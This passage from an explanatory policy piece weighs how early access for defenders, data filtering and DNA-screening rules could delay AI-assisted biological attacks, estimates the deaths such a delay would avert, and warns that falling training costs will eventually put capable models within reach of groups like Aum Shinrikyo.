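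A company can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders a model before selling it. Project Glasswing gave them a head start of about two months, but that helps much less in biology than in software. The new American rules on DNA screening don't take full effect until October 2027, and the hardest defences in RAND's plan would take more than four years, over twelve times as long as a four-month buffer.

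Even a short delay could save lives, though. Righetti's central estimates imply about 21,000 extra deaths a year from AI-assisted epidemics, so a four-month delay would prevent about 7,000 on average. On Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 a year, it would prevent about 33,000. Open-weight developers could extend the delay for biology by filtering their training data, without holding back the rest of the model. Greenblatt guessed that this might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. Moonshot has shown that a Chinese company will sometimes do this for hacking even when no law requires it.

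But today's developers can't withhold the capability indefinitely if training keeps getting cheaper. In *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Kembery (2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about a thousandfold in five years. He warns that this would undermine rules that apply only to models trained on huge computing clusters. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $100,000 in 2028. A group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could then train its own if it had people who knew how, and no company's filters or vetting would apply.
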